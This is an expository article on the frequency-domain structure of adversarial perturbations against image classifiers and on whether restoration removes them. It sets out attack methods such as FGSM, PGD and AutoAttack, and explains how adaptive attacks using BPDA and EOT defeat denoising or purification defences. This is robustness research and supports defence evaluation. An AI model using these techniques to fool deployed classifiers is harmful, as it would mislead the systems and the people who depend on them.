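# Frequency-domain characteristics of adversarial image perturbations and their removal by restoration

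## Background on images, attacks and frequency

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes and adds to an image to make a classifier mislabel it. A classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Researchers often study these perturbations with signal processing tools, which describe an image by its coarse and fine variation instead of pixel by pixel. Their interest is partly practical, because if attacks occupied one range of frequencies and image content another, restoration (processing, such as denoising, meant to return a degraded image to its clean form) could remove the attack and keep the picture.

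Whether restoration protects a classifier from an adversarial perturbation depends on three things that are easy to confuse: which frequencies hold most of the perturbation's energy, which frequencies the classifier is vulnerable to, and whether restoration still helps once the attacker accounts for it. Most of the energy might be in fine detail while a weaker, coarser component causes the misclassification. A filter that removes an existing attack may have no effect on one designed with knowledge of the filter.

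### Images as sums of waves

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, running from 0 for black to 255 for white. Researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values lie between 0 and 1. A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection used in much of this research, measure 32 × 32 pixels, so each contains 3,072 numbers.

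The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites a grid as a sum of waves, each a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes. For a grid $x$ with $M$ rows and $N$ columns it computes, for each pair of whole numbers $k$ and $l$,

$$\hat{x}[k,l]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{MN}}\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x[m,n]\,e^{-2\pi i\,(mk/M+nl/N)}$$

The symbol $e^{-i\theta}$ means $\cos\theta-i\sin\theta$. The formula therefore multiplies the image by striped patterns with $k$ cycles from top to bottom and $l$ cycles from left to right, and adds up the products. A large total means the image contains a lot of that pattern. Each total is a complex number. Its length is the amplitude, which is the strength of the stripes, and its angle is the phase, which determines where the light stripes fall. The power spectrum contains only the squared amplitudes, so it discards the phases. According to its documentation,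 NumPy, a numerical library for Python, uses the same formula without the factor in front by default and offers the scaled version as an option. Published spectra also differ in whether they include this factor.

On a 32-pixel grid, the finest stripes alternate from one pixel to the next, which makes 16 cycles across the grid. Higher counts produce no new patterns. For example, 31 cycles give the same pixel values as one cycle running in the opposite direction. Plots of spectra often put the lowest frequency in the centre and the highest frequencies at the edges, as in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019).

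With the factor $1/\sqrt{MN}$ in place, the transform preserves energy, meaning the sum of squares. This is Parseval's theorem:

$$\sum_{m,n}|x[m,n]|^2=\sum_{k,l}|\hat{x}[k,l]|^2$$

The orthonormal discrete Fourier transform preserves a perturbation's energy, which is its sum of squares, as two examples on a 32 × 32 grid illustrate. Changing a single pixel by $c$ gives each of the 1,024 frequencies an amplitude of $c/32$, and the squares of these amplitudes add up to $c^2$. Changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$, up and down in a checkerboard, puts all the energy at one frequency with amplitude $32\varepsilon$, and the sum of squares is $1{,}024\,\varepsilon^2$ in both pixels and frequencies.

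By Parseval's theorem, the error between an image and an approximation of it has the same size whether it is measured in pixels or in frequencies. *Spectral Representations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) uses this fact. It also means that the energy of a perturbation can be divided among frequency bands without losing or double-counting any. The theorem extends to multiplying a grid of weights by an image, entry by entry, and adding the results, as in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022). The total is the same when computed from the two spectra, provided that one of them is replaced by its complex conjugate. A linear classifier's response to a perturbation is therefore a sum of contributions from separate frequencies.

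The transform is also linear, so the spectrum of an attacked image is the clean spectrum plus the spectrum of the perturbation. Amplitudes do not add in this way, because waves with opposite phases cancel. Subtracting the power spectrum of the clean image from that of the attacked image therefore does not, in general, give the power spectrum of the attack.

### The 1/f spectrum of natural images

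Photographs of ordinary scenes hold most of their energy in coarse variation. Averaged over many pictures and all stripe directions, amplitude falls roughly as $1/f$, where $f$ is the frequency, and power as $1/f^2$. A wave with 16 cycles across the picture therefore has about 1/16 of the amplitude and 1/256 of the power of a wave with one cycle.

The regularity has been in the literature since 1987, and later measurements support it. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a power-spectrum slope of about −2 for 12,000 patches from the van Hateren collection of photographs, over more than a tenfold range of frequencies. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) found a slope of −2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies for fifteen patches of one photograph of the Okavango Delta. Ruderman's older measurements put the exponent slightly lower, at 2 −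 0.19. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) recounts that when he reduced all his greyscale images to pure black and white, the correction changed only from 0.19 to 0.20. *Multiscale Relevance* warns that non-linear changes of pixel values should strongly alter a power spectrum even when the picture looks the same. That may well be true of a single image's spectrum, but Ruderman's test suggests that the average slope is less sensitive to such changes.

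In *pattern theory*, a mathematical account of perception, this slope follows from self-similarity, meaning that the statistics of a large collection of images stay the same when one zooms in or out. Every doubling of frequency, such as from 1 to 2 cycles or from 8 to 16, must then hold the same energy. The number of different waves in such a range grows as $f^2$, because they fill a ring in the two-dimensional plane of frequencies. The power of each wave must therefore shrink as $1/f^2$ to keep the total constant. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) cites a 1997 explanation for the self-similarity, in which scenes are collages of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law.

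Photographs have much less energy at high frequencies than at low ones, and this slope affects what "high-frequency" means. Random noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has a flat spectrum, yet it looks rich in fine detail next to a photograph. Yin and colleagues therefore use "high" and "low" only in this relative sense. A perturbation with equal energy at every frequency would overwhelm an image's highest frequencies and barely change its lowest.

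### Cosine and wavelet transforms

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) uses cosines only. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, write it for a row of $N$ values as

$$g[k]=\lambda_k\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x[n]\cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N},\qquad \lambda_0=\sqrt{1/N},\quad \lambda_k=\sqrt{2/N}\ \text{ for } k\ge 1$$

For an image, the DCT is applied along the rows and then along the columns. Its coefficients are real numbers with no separate phase, $k$ counts half-cycles, and Parseval's theorem still holds with these values of $\lambda_k$. The DCT differs from the DFT mainly in how it treats the image's borders. The DFT treats the image as a tile that repeats forever, so a bright left edge meets a dark right edge in a sharp jump, which produces spurious fine detail. The DCT avoids this jump by treating the image as mirrored at its borders.

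JPEG compression applies the DCT to blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, which gives 64 frequencies per block. Maiya and colleagues number them from 0 to 63 and call 0 to 32 low and 33 to 63 high. These labels do not apply to frequencies measured across a whole image. The lowest nonzero frequency in a block, half a cycle per 8 pixels, corresponds to 2 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image and 14 across an image 224 pixels wide.

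Fourier and cosine waves run across the whole grid or block, whereas a wavelet transform uses short ripples, each with a position and a scale. The simplest version, the Haar transform, replaces neighbouring values $a$ and $b$ by $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, keeps the differences as fine detail, and repeats the procedure on the sums to get coarser layers. An edge in one corner produces large coefficients only in that corner, so denoising methods can shrink the small coefficients and leave edges mostly unchanged. Wavelets are less precise about frequency, since each layer covers a whole band.

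### How attackers compute perturbations

A classifier's loss is a number that is high when it gives the correct class a low probability; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe an attack as a search for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible within a limit:

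$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $y$ is its correct class and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. Under an L-infinity limit ($p=\infty$), no value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under an L2 limit ($p=2$), the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed $\varepsilon$.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solved the L-infinity problem approximately in a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

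$$\delta=\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ is a grid of the same shape as the image, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding image value rises. FGSM keeps only the signs and moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", which introduced FGSM, explains its success with a linear model. If the model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, the step shifts its output by $\varepsilon mn$. Each change is at most $\varepsilon$, but they all push the output the same way, so the total grows with the number of inputs. Random noise pushes in both directions and mostly cancels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a neural network of the time misclassified 89.4% of the images attacked with $\varepsilon=0.25$.

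Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ brings the result back inside the limit, which for L-infinity means clipping each value. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit. For an L2 limit, the attacker replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its length. An L2 step therefore has the same spectrum as the gradient, up to scale, whereas taking signs is non-linear and, as Maiya and colleagues point out, leaks some low-frequency information into high frequencies.

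Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) later qualified this, reporting that PGD sometimes makes a weak model look strong because its step size is fixed and it relies on cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when a classifier is very confident.

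Two other attacks recur in this literature. The C&W attack, which Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, combines four attacks: two self-tuning versions of PGD, a minimum-size attack called FAB, and a gradient-free random search called Square Attack. Croce and Hein tested it on more than 50 published classifiers. For 13 of them, robust accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly under a stated attack and perturbation size) was more than 10% lower than the published figure.

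PGD is also used to train classifiers. Standard training uses only clean images, while adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, attacks the images during training and adjusts the classifier to classify the attacked versions correctly.

How large are these perturbations? A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L-infinity, about 3% of the range from black to white. If an attack changes all 3,072 values by that much, its L2 norm is

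$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 55.43\times 0.0314\approx 1.74$$

By Parseval's theorem, the spectrum has the same norm however the plus and minus signs are arranged. An attacker with an L2 limit of 1.74 could also change only four values by 0.87 each, which anyone would see. The norm also grows with image size. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, half the per-value limit, 4/255, allows an L2 norm of 6.09.

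### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the classifier's weights and any defence around it, except the outcome of random draws made while the system runs. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the answers, or build the attack on a substitute model. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier but not the restoration step in front of it. In *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) claim that denoising and then enlarging each image gives strong protection against grey-box attacks.

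An adaptive attack is designed against the whole system, including the restoration step. Knowing the defence is not enough to design one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. The inventors of nearly all these defences had already run adaptive tests of their own.

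Restoration creates two technical obstacles for an adaptive attacker. Some steps, such as rounding values during compression, have no useful gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, get round this with the Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Let $g$ be the restoration step and $f$ the classifier. The attacker runs the real system forwards, and when computing the gradient backwards replaces $g$ with a smooth stand-in. A good restoration step changes its input only slightly, so the simplest stand-in is to pretend that $g$ does nothing:

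$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

where $\hat{x}$ now means the current attacked image. In words, restore the image, take the classifier's gradient there, and apply it to the unrestored image. The gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so BPDA often needs more steps. Using the stand-in in the forward direction as well worked far worse, or not at all, in their tests. If the restoration step enlarges the image, the stand-in has to enlarge it too, for instance by plain interpolation.

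Randomness is the other obstacle. If a defence adds fresh noise to each input, a gradient computed under one draw may point the wrong way under the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) takes $n$ independent draws $r_1,\dots,r_n$ of the randomness, computes the gradient under each, and follows the average:

$$\bar{G}(x)=\frac{\nabla_x F(x;r_1)+\dots+\nabla_x F(x;r_n)}{n}$$

where $F(x;r)$ is the output of the whole defended system under draw $r$.

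Every step then costs $n$ gradient computations, an expense that tempts evaluators to use too few draws when the restoration model is large.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that were accepted at one 2018 conference and claimed white-box robustness. They found that seven depended on unusable gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partially. A year later, Mustafa and colleagues still presented it as an advantage that an attacker could not differentiate through their defence. A failed attack with BPDA or EOT is weak evidence of robustness, because the approximation may be poor. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend checking that many small steps beat one large step, and that a white-box attack beats a black-box one. If an attack with no size limit does not reach 100% success, the attack itself is faulty.

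## How the spectrum of a perturbation is measured

To measure the spectrum of a perturbation, researchers subtract the clean image from the attacked one, transform the difference into the frequency domain, average over many images and over rings of equal frequency, and plot the result. There are several ways to do each step, and the choice can determine whether the same attack appears high-frequency.

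### From a pair of images to a curve

Subtracting the clean image $x$ from the attacked image leaves the perturbation $\delta$, one grid of small positive and negative numbers for each colour. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, transform each one separately and average the three power spectra:

$$P[k,l]=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{c\in\{R,G,B\}}|\hat\delta_c[k,l]|^2$$

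Converting the perturbation to greyscale first would hide part of the attack, although it would be simpler. If an attack raises red and lowers green by the same amount, the two changes can cancel in the conversion.

Averaging over images has to come after taking absolute values, because the complex coefficients of unrelated perturbations have unrelated phases and would average toward zero. Yin and colleagues average amplitudes, while Shao and colleagues average powers. For noise-like perturbations, the square of the average amplitude is $\pi/4$, or about 79%, of the average power, so squaring an average-amplitude curve does not give the average-power curve exactly.

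Both groups keep only the attacks that succeeded. Shao and colleagues had an average of 1,945 per classifier, from a test set of 2,500 images. A robust classifier's spectrum therefore comes from fewer images than a weak one's, probably the ones whose predicted class was easiest to change.

The average is still a two-dimensional map. To turn it into a curve, researchers count $k$ and $l$ outwards from zero in both directions, compute $f=\sqrt{k^2+l^2}$ for each coefficient, and group the coefficients into rings about one cycle wide. A ring at frequency $f$ contains roughly $2\pi f$ coefficients, so summing over each ring gives a very different curve from averaging. For a perturbation with the same energy in every coefficient, the sums rise in proportion to $f$, while the averages stay constant.

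Published descriptions do not always make clear whether the spectrum was summed or averaged over each ring. Shao and colleagues write in their results that they summed and in their methods that they averaged. They then measure the area under the curve in octaves, bands whose upper limit is twice the lower one. For images 224 pixels wide, the top octave runs from 56 to 112 cycles per image. A perturbation with a flat spectrum would have 75% of its area there if they summed and 50% if they averaged. Their curves rise towards high frequencies, but a flat spectrum would also give a rising curve if they summed. Their main comparisons are between classifiers measured in the same way, so the ambiguity matters mostly when comparing their curves with another paper's.

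The same confusion occurs in research on images generated by neural networks, which uses the same kind of curve. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) defines an "azimuthal integral" of the power spectrum. The integral is taken over the angle, so it equals $2\pi$ times the ring average and does not grow with the ring's length. Code with the same name in *F-Drop&Match* (2021) averages over the coefficients in each ring.

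On a 224-pixel grid, horizontal and vertical waves reach at most 112 cycles per image, but diagonal waves reach 158. If the rings stop at 112, the curve omits the corners of the frequency map, which hold 21% of all coefficients.

### What can distort the curve

A spectrum measured from a single image is noisy. Even if the perturbation is pure random noise, whose expected spectrum is flat, the power at any one frequency has a standard deviation as large as its mean. Averaging over a ring of frequencies reduces the error to roughly 50% at one cycle and 14% at 16 cycles; it helps less at low frequencies because the rings are smaller. Averaging over a thousand unrelated perturbations reduces both figures by a factor of about 32. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) averages 2,000 perturbations, and Shao and colleagues also resample theirs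 10,000 times to put a confidence interval around each curve. A spectrum of one super-resolved photograph can look striking, but it has not been averaged over images and has no such confidence interval.

Logarithmic scales are hard to avoid because the power of a typical photograph falls so steeply with frequency. On a scale that fits this drop, a perturbation with twice as much power at one end of the spectrum as at the other looks almost flat. Averaging the logarithms of the powers and converting back also underestimates the average power, giving only 56% of the true value for noise-like coefficients. Another common method is to plot $\log(1+\text{amplitude})$, but the result depends on how the transform is scaled. For a perturbation of 8/255 with a flat spectrum on a 32 × 32 grid, the amplitude is about 0.03 with the factor $1/\sqrt{MN}$ and about 1 without it. The logarithm hardly changes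 the shape of the plot in the first case but compresses it considerably in the second. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) reports the energy in a few broad bands alongside a log-magnitude map averaged over 100 images, so readers can check the colours against numbers.

Borders cause trouble because the Fourier transform treats the image as a repeating tile. Take a smooth ramp that brightens by $h$ from left to right across $N$ pixels, in an image that is also $N$ pixels high. It contains no fine detail, yet the jump where one tile meets the next gives the wave with $k$ cycles an amplitude of

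$$\frac{h}{2\sin(\pi k/N)}$$

For $h=0.5$ and $N=32$, this is 0.25 at 16 cycles, about twice what a typical photograph has there. Such jumps appear in a plot of the spectrum as a bright cross through the centre. They inflate the spectrum of the image but have little effect on that of the perturbation, whose jumps cannot exceed twice the attack's limit. Dividing the perturbation's spectrum by the image's therefore underestimates the damage along the cross.

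The usual remedy is a window, which fades the image out towards its borders. According to *Periodic Artifact Reduction in Fourier transforms of Full Field Atomic Resolution Images* (2022), windowing blurs the spectrum and can discard useful information near the edges. *2D Discrete Fourier Transform with Simultaneous Edge Artifact Removal for Real-Time Applications* (2016) implements a method by Moisan that avoids both problems. The method records the jumps between opposite borders in an otherwise empty image, finds the smooth background that would produce them, and subtracts that background. Finding the background means solving Poisson's equation, which in the frequency domain only requires dividing each coefficient by $2\cos(2\pi k/M)+2\cos(2\pi l/N)-4$. The zero-frequency coefficient, where the divisor is zero, stays at zero.

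Resizing an image changes where a given frequency falls on a normalized frequency axis. Sixteen cycles per image is at the top of the axis for a 32-pixel image, but a seventh of the way up for a 224-pixel image. A CIFAR-10 perturbation enlarged to 224 pixels will therefore look low-frequency on an axis labeled from 0 to 1, whatever its original spectrum.

Enlarging an image can also create frequencies that were not in the original. *Improving Feature Stability during Upsampling* (Agnihotri, Grabinski and Keuper, 2023) starts with the crudest method, which inserts zeros between the existing pixels and so repeats the original spectrum at higher frequencies. Linear interpolation weakens these copies without removing them, and it also weakens the original waves unevenly. When it doubles a row of 32 pixels, for example, a wave with 8 cycles keeps 85% of its amplitude, and a false wave with 24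 cycles appears at 15% of that original amplitude. To avoid both problems, one can take the image's Fourier transform, pad the spectrum with zeros at the new high frequencies and transform back. Shrinking an image can make a fine perturbation reach the classifier as a coarse one. Dropping every other pixel from a row of 64, for example, turns a wave with 24 cycles into one with 8.

Saving an attacked image with 8 bits per value rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 1/255, which can change the measured spectrum. A one-step FGSM attack of exactly 8/255 already lands on these multiples, so it is unchanged except for clipping at black and white. Most other attacks pick up a rounding error of about $1/(255\sqrt{12})$, or 0.0011, with a nearly flat spectrum. This error is 28 times smaller than a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255, but if an attack has almost no energy in some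 band, the energy plotted there may be mostly rounding error. Rounding also removes changes smaller than half a step, so a spectrum computed before saving can describe a perturbation that the saved file no longer contains.

### Subtracting two amplitude spectra

Subtracting the clean image's amplitude spectrum from the attacked image's gives a different quantity from the perturbation's amplitude spectrum, because amplitudes carry no information about phase. For example, shifting an image one pixel to the right and moving the last column to the front leaves every amplitude unchanged, so the difference between the two amplitude spectra is zero everywhere. The difference between the two images is not zero. Its amplitude at $l$ cycles is $2\sin(\pi l/N)$ times that of the original image, a factor that reaches 2 at the finest frequency.

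Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the perturbation's Fourier coefficient $\hat\delta$ and the image's coefficient at the same frequency. A small perturbation changes the image's amplitude at that frequency by approximately $|\hat\delta|\cos\varphi$. If all angles are equally likely, $\cos^2\varphi$ averages one half, so subtracting the clean image's amplitudes from the perturbed image's misses about half of the perturbation's energy.

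Power spectra behave differently:

$$|\hat x+\hat\delta|^2-|\hat x|^2=|\hat\delta|^2+2\,|\hat x|\,|\hat\delta|\cos\varphi$$

If the phases of the attack are unrelated to those of the image, the last term averages to zero over many images, leaving the perturbation's power. Where the perturbation has 1.6% of the image's amplitude, the last term is typically about 90 times as large as the perturbation's power, and it takes around 8,000 images to average it down to the same size at a single frequency. Subtracting the images first avoids this problem.

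### Three yardsticks for "high-frequency"

Even with a correct spectrum, whether a perturbation is "mostly high-frequency" depends on the measure used. If a perturbation on a 32 × 32 grid has equal energy at every frequency, the central 16 × 16 block of the frequency map, which holds the coarser waves, contains 256 of the 1,024 coefficients and therefore 25% of the energy. The other 75% is outside the block, so the perturbation is mostly high-frequency when measured by total energy, but only because there are more high frequencies than low ones.

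*Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components* (2019) measures the energy inside a progressively larger square centred on the lowest frequency, averaged over 5,000 images. If a perturbation's energy were spread evenly across all frequencies, a 9 × 9 square would hold 8% of it.

The measured share of high-frequency energy also depends on the cut-off. Yin and colleagues measure this share in image corruptions such as fog and noise with a filter that keeps a 27 × 27 square around the highest frequency. That square covers 71% of the coefficients on a CIFAR-10 grid, so 71% of the energy in noise with a flat spectrum counts as high-frequency. Because the square is centred on the finest diagonal pattern, it leaves out the finest purely horizontal and vertical stripes. *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2021) counts only the last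 quarter of the frequency axis as high, or 12 to 16 cycles on the same grid. The same noise has 34% of its energy in those rings, or 56% with the corners included.

Dividing each band's energy by its number of coefficients removes this dependence, so the flat perturbation has the same value in every band. A ring average is the same measure plotted as a curve against frequency.

A third possibility is to divide the perturbation by the image, frequency by frequency. To see what this does, take a model image, not a real one, whose amplitude at frequency $f$ is exactly $2/f$. On a 32 × 32 grid its pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.28, a plausible contrast for a photograph. Add a perturbation that changes every pixel by 8/255 up or down at random. Its expected spectrum is flat, with a typical amplitude of $8/255\approx 0.031$ at every frequency. The ratio of perturbation to image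 is

$$K(f)=\frac{8/255}{2/f}\approx 0.0157\,f$$

| Cycles per image | Image amplitude | Perturbation amplitude | Ratio $K$ | Typical phase error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.031 | 1.6% | 0.6° |
| 2 | 1 | 0.031 | 3.1% | 1.3° |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 6.3% | 2.5° |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 12.5% | 5.1° |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 25% | 10.2° |

By this yardstick, the same flat perturbation is strongly high-frequency, since the ratio is 16 times as large at 16 cycles as at one.

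These differences explain some apparent contradictions in the literature. Yin and colleagues correctly describe the same spectrum, from attacks on a classifier with standard training, both as uniform across frequencies and as concentrated in high frequencies relative to natural images. Maiya and colleagues call it a misconception that adversarial examples are high-frequency noise, but to judge this, a reader needs to know which measure the opposing claim was based on.

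The choice of measure should depend on the purpose. Total energy shows how much of the perturbation a given filter would remove, energy per coefficient shows whether the attack changes some frequencies more than others, and the ratio to the image shows where there is still mostly intact content that a restoration method can use. None of them measures the effect on the classifier. Shao and colleagues call their curve a "reliance profile" because they argue that an attack with a limited budget will put its energy where the classifier is most sensitive. The curve alone cannot confirm this hypothesis.

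### Why phase errors grow with frequency

The last column of the table follows from a short calculation. At a given frequency, write the image's coefficient as $Ae^{i\alpha}$ and the perturbation's as $KAe^{i(\alpha+\varphi)}$, so that $K$ is the ratio of their amplitudes and $\varphi$ the angle between them. Their sum is

$$Ae^{i\alpha}\,(1+Ke^{i\varphi})$$

The factor in brackets turns the coefficient by

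$$\Delta\theta=\arctan\frac{K\sin\varphi}{1+K\cos\varphi}\approx K\sin\varphi$$

where the approximation holds for small $K$. If every angle $\varphi$ is equally likely, $\sin^2\varphi$ averages one half, and the typical (root-mean-square) phase error is $K/\sqrt2$ radians. In the model image this is 0.011 radians at one cycle and 0.18 at 16 cycles, or 0.6° and 10.2°. An attacker who could choose the angles freely would reach at most $\arcsin K$, which is 14.5° at 16 cycles.

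Since $K$ is proportional to $f$ here, the phase error and the relative change in amplitude both rise with frequency, even though the perturbation's spectrum is flat. The relative change in amplitude is approximately $K\cos\varphi$, and its typical size is the same as that of the phase error.

*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar formula for the random noise that a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, adds to its input. The derivation replaces the arctangent by its argument but keeps the denominator, which gives a variance of $1/\sqrt{1-K^2}-1$. For small $K$ this is about $K^2/2$, in agreement with the result above. At $K=0.25$ the formula gives a typical error of 10.4°, close to the exact value of 10.2°. The formula fails as $K$ approaches 1, where it grows without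 limit although the true typical error is 52°.

Pei and colleagues compared 512 ImageNet photographs with attacked versions and found that the average percentage change in amplitude and the average change in phase both tend to rise with frequency. A perturbation with a flat spectrum would produce the same trend. On the model image, it would change the amplitude by an average of 1% at one cycle and 16% at 16 cycles. Their curves therefore support the claim that low frequencies of an attacked image are closer to the original, which their restoration method relies on, but don't show that the attacks put more energy into high frequencies. They also state that image amplitude typically falls as $1/f^2$ or $1/f^3$, which is steeper than the $1/f$ found in most measurements of photographs and would make the trend stronger.

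### Separating restoration distortion from what survives

Restoration adds a complication, because it changes clean images too. Let $T$ be the restoration step. Adding and subtracting $T(x)$ gives

$$T(x+\delta)-x=\big[T(x)-x\big]+\big[T(x+\delta)-T(x)\big]$$

The left side is the total error, which is the restored attacked image minus the clean one. The first bracket is the restoration distortion, which $T$ would cause without any attack. The second is the surviving perturbation. The identity holds for any $T$ and, because the Fourier transform is linear, at every frequency.

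Comparing the restored attacked image with the clean image gives only the total on the left side, and very different restoration steps can produce the same total. A step that does nothing adds no distortion but leaves the whole perturbation in place. Another might remove the perturbation completely but blur the image enough to leave it just as far from the clean image.

The total error can be misleading. Suppose $T$ is a filter that keeps the central 16 × 16 block of the model image's frequencies and deletes the rest. The flat perturbation of 8/255 starts with an L2 norm of 1.0. The filter leaves a quarter of its energy, so its norm falls to 0.5. But the filter also deletes the image's own fine detail, which has a norm of about 4.2. These two errors occupy different frequencies, so their energies add, and the total error is also about 4.2. The filter has removed three quarters of the perturbation's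 energy but left the image about four times as far from the original as the attack did. When the distortion and the surviving perturbation overlap in frequency, their energies may not simply add, because the two can partly cancel or reinforce each other.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found the same pattern in practice. They purified attacked CIFAR-10 images with a diffusion model, which first adds noise to the image and then removes it. The average L2 distance to the clean image rose from 1.08 to 3.64. When they passed many slightly different versions of an image through the model with the same random noise each time, the spread of these versions shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. The model moved all of them far from the original, but to nearly the same place, so the L2 distance alone would wrongly suggest that purification made matters worse. The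 spread describes typical small changes around an image, so a perturbation designed against the model could shrink less.

Holding the noise fixed is essential to this measurement. If $\xi$ and $\xi'$ are two draws of the noise, then

$$T_{\xi'}(x+\delta)-T_{\xi}(x)=\big[T_{\xi'}(x+\delta)-T_{\xi'}(x)\big]+\big[T_{\xi'}(x)-T_{\xi}(x)\big]$$

and the second bracket has nothing to do with the attack. It can easily dominate. When Liu and Wei let the noise vary and kept the input image the same, the outputs spread to a radius of 3.28.

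Super-resolution makes $T(x)$ larger than $x$, so the two cannot be subtracted directly. Computing the distortion requires an enlarged copy of the clean image, and the method of enlargement adds its own error. The surviving perturbation can be computed without this copy, because both restored images have the same size. Comparing it with the original perturbation requires counting frequency in cycles per image and, with the $1/\sqrt{MN}$ scaling, dividing its amplitudes by the enlargement factor. This division is needed because the same picture at twice the width and height has four times the energy.

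For a linear filter, the ratio of surviving to original amplitude at each frequency is the filter's response. Restoration networks are nonlinear, so energy that enters at one frequency can leave at another. A low ratio at 16 cycles may therefore mean that the network removed the perturbation at that frequency, or that it shifted part of it to lower frequencies.

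## Where the energy of an attack lies

The spectrum of an adversarial perturbation depends on the classifier, the images used to train it and the attack's rules. Published spectra for classifiers with standard training range from nearly flat to clearly low-frequency. The way a gradient-following attack distributes its energy explains much of this spread.

### How a gradient attack divides its energy

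Let $g=\nabla_x L$ be the gradient of the loss at the clean image. A small perturbation changes the loss by approximately the sum of the products of the entries of $g$ and $\delta$. By Parseval's theorem, the two spectra give the same total:

$$L(x+\delta)-L(x)\approx\sum_{m,n}g[m,n]\,\delta[m,n]=\sum_{k,l}|\hat g[k,l]|\,|\hat\delta[k,l]|\cos\theta[k,l]$$

Here $\theta$ is the phase difference between the gradient and the perturbation at each frequency. At a given frequency, the perturbation raises the loss most when its stripes line up with the gradient's, contributes nothing when they are a quarter of a cycle apart, and lowers the loss when they are half a cycle apart.

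Under an L2 limit, the attacker has a fixed amount of energy to distribute across frequencies. The loss rises most when the perturbation's amplitudes are proportional to the gradient's, not when all the energy goes to the frequency where the classifier is most sensitive. Suppose the gradient has amplitude 3 at one frequency and 4 at another, and the limit is 1. Putting all the energy at the stronger frequency raises the loss by 4. Amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 use the same energy, since $0.36+0.64=1$, but raise the loss by $0.6\times3+0.8\times4=5$. A one-step L2 attack therefore has the same spectrum as the gradient, and a frequency with half the sensitivity of another gets a quarter as much energy.

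This supports the idea behind the "reliance profiles" of Shao and colleagues, but only for a single step. After that step, the attacker computes a new gradient at a slightly different image, so the final perturbation combines gradients that may have different spectra.

### What taking signs does to the spectrum

Because FGSM moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$, its perturbations have the same total energy for any gradient without zeros. To see where this energy goes, split the signs into a multiple of the gradient and a remainder $r$ that is perpendicular to it:

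$$\mathrm{sign}(g)=a\,g+r,\qquad \sum_{m,n}g[m,n]\,r[m,n]=0$$

For a gradient with $n$ values, the multiple of the gradient holds this share of the energy:

$$\frac{\|g\|_1^2}{n\,\|g\|_2^2}$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. The share is about 81% if the gradient is a single wave and 64% if its values follow a bell curve. It is lower still if a few pixels have very large gradients and most have small ones. The remainder adds nothing to the first-order change in loss. With bell-curve gradients, therefore, more than a third of the energy of an FGSM perturbation appears in the spectrum without helping the attack, at least to first order.

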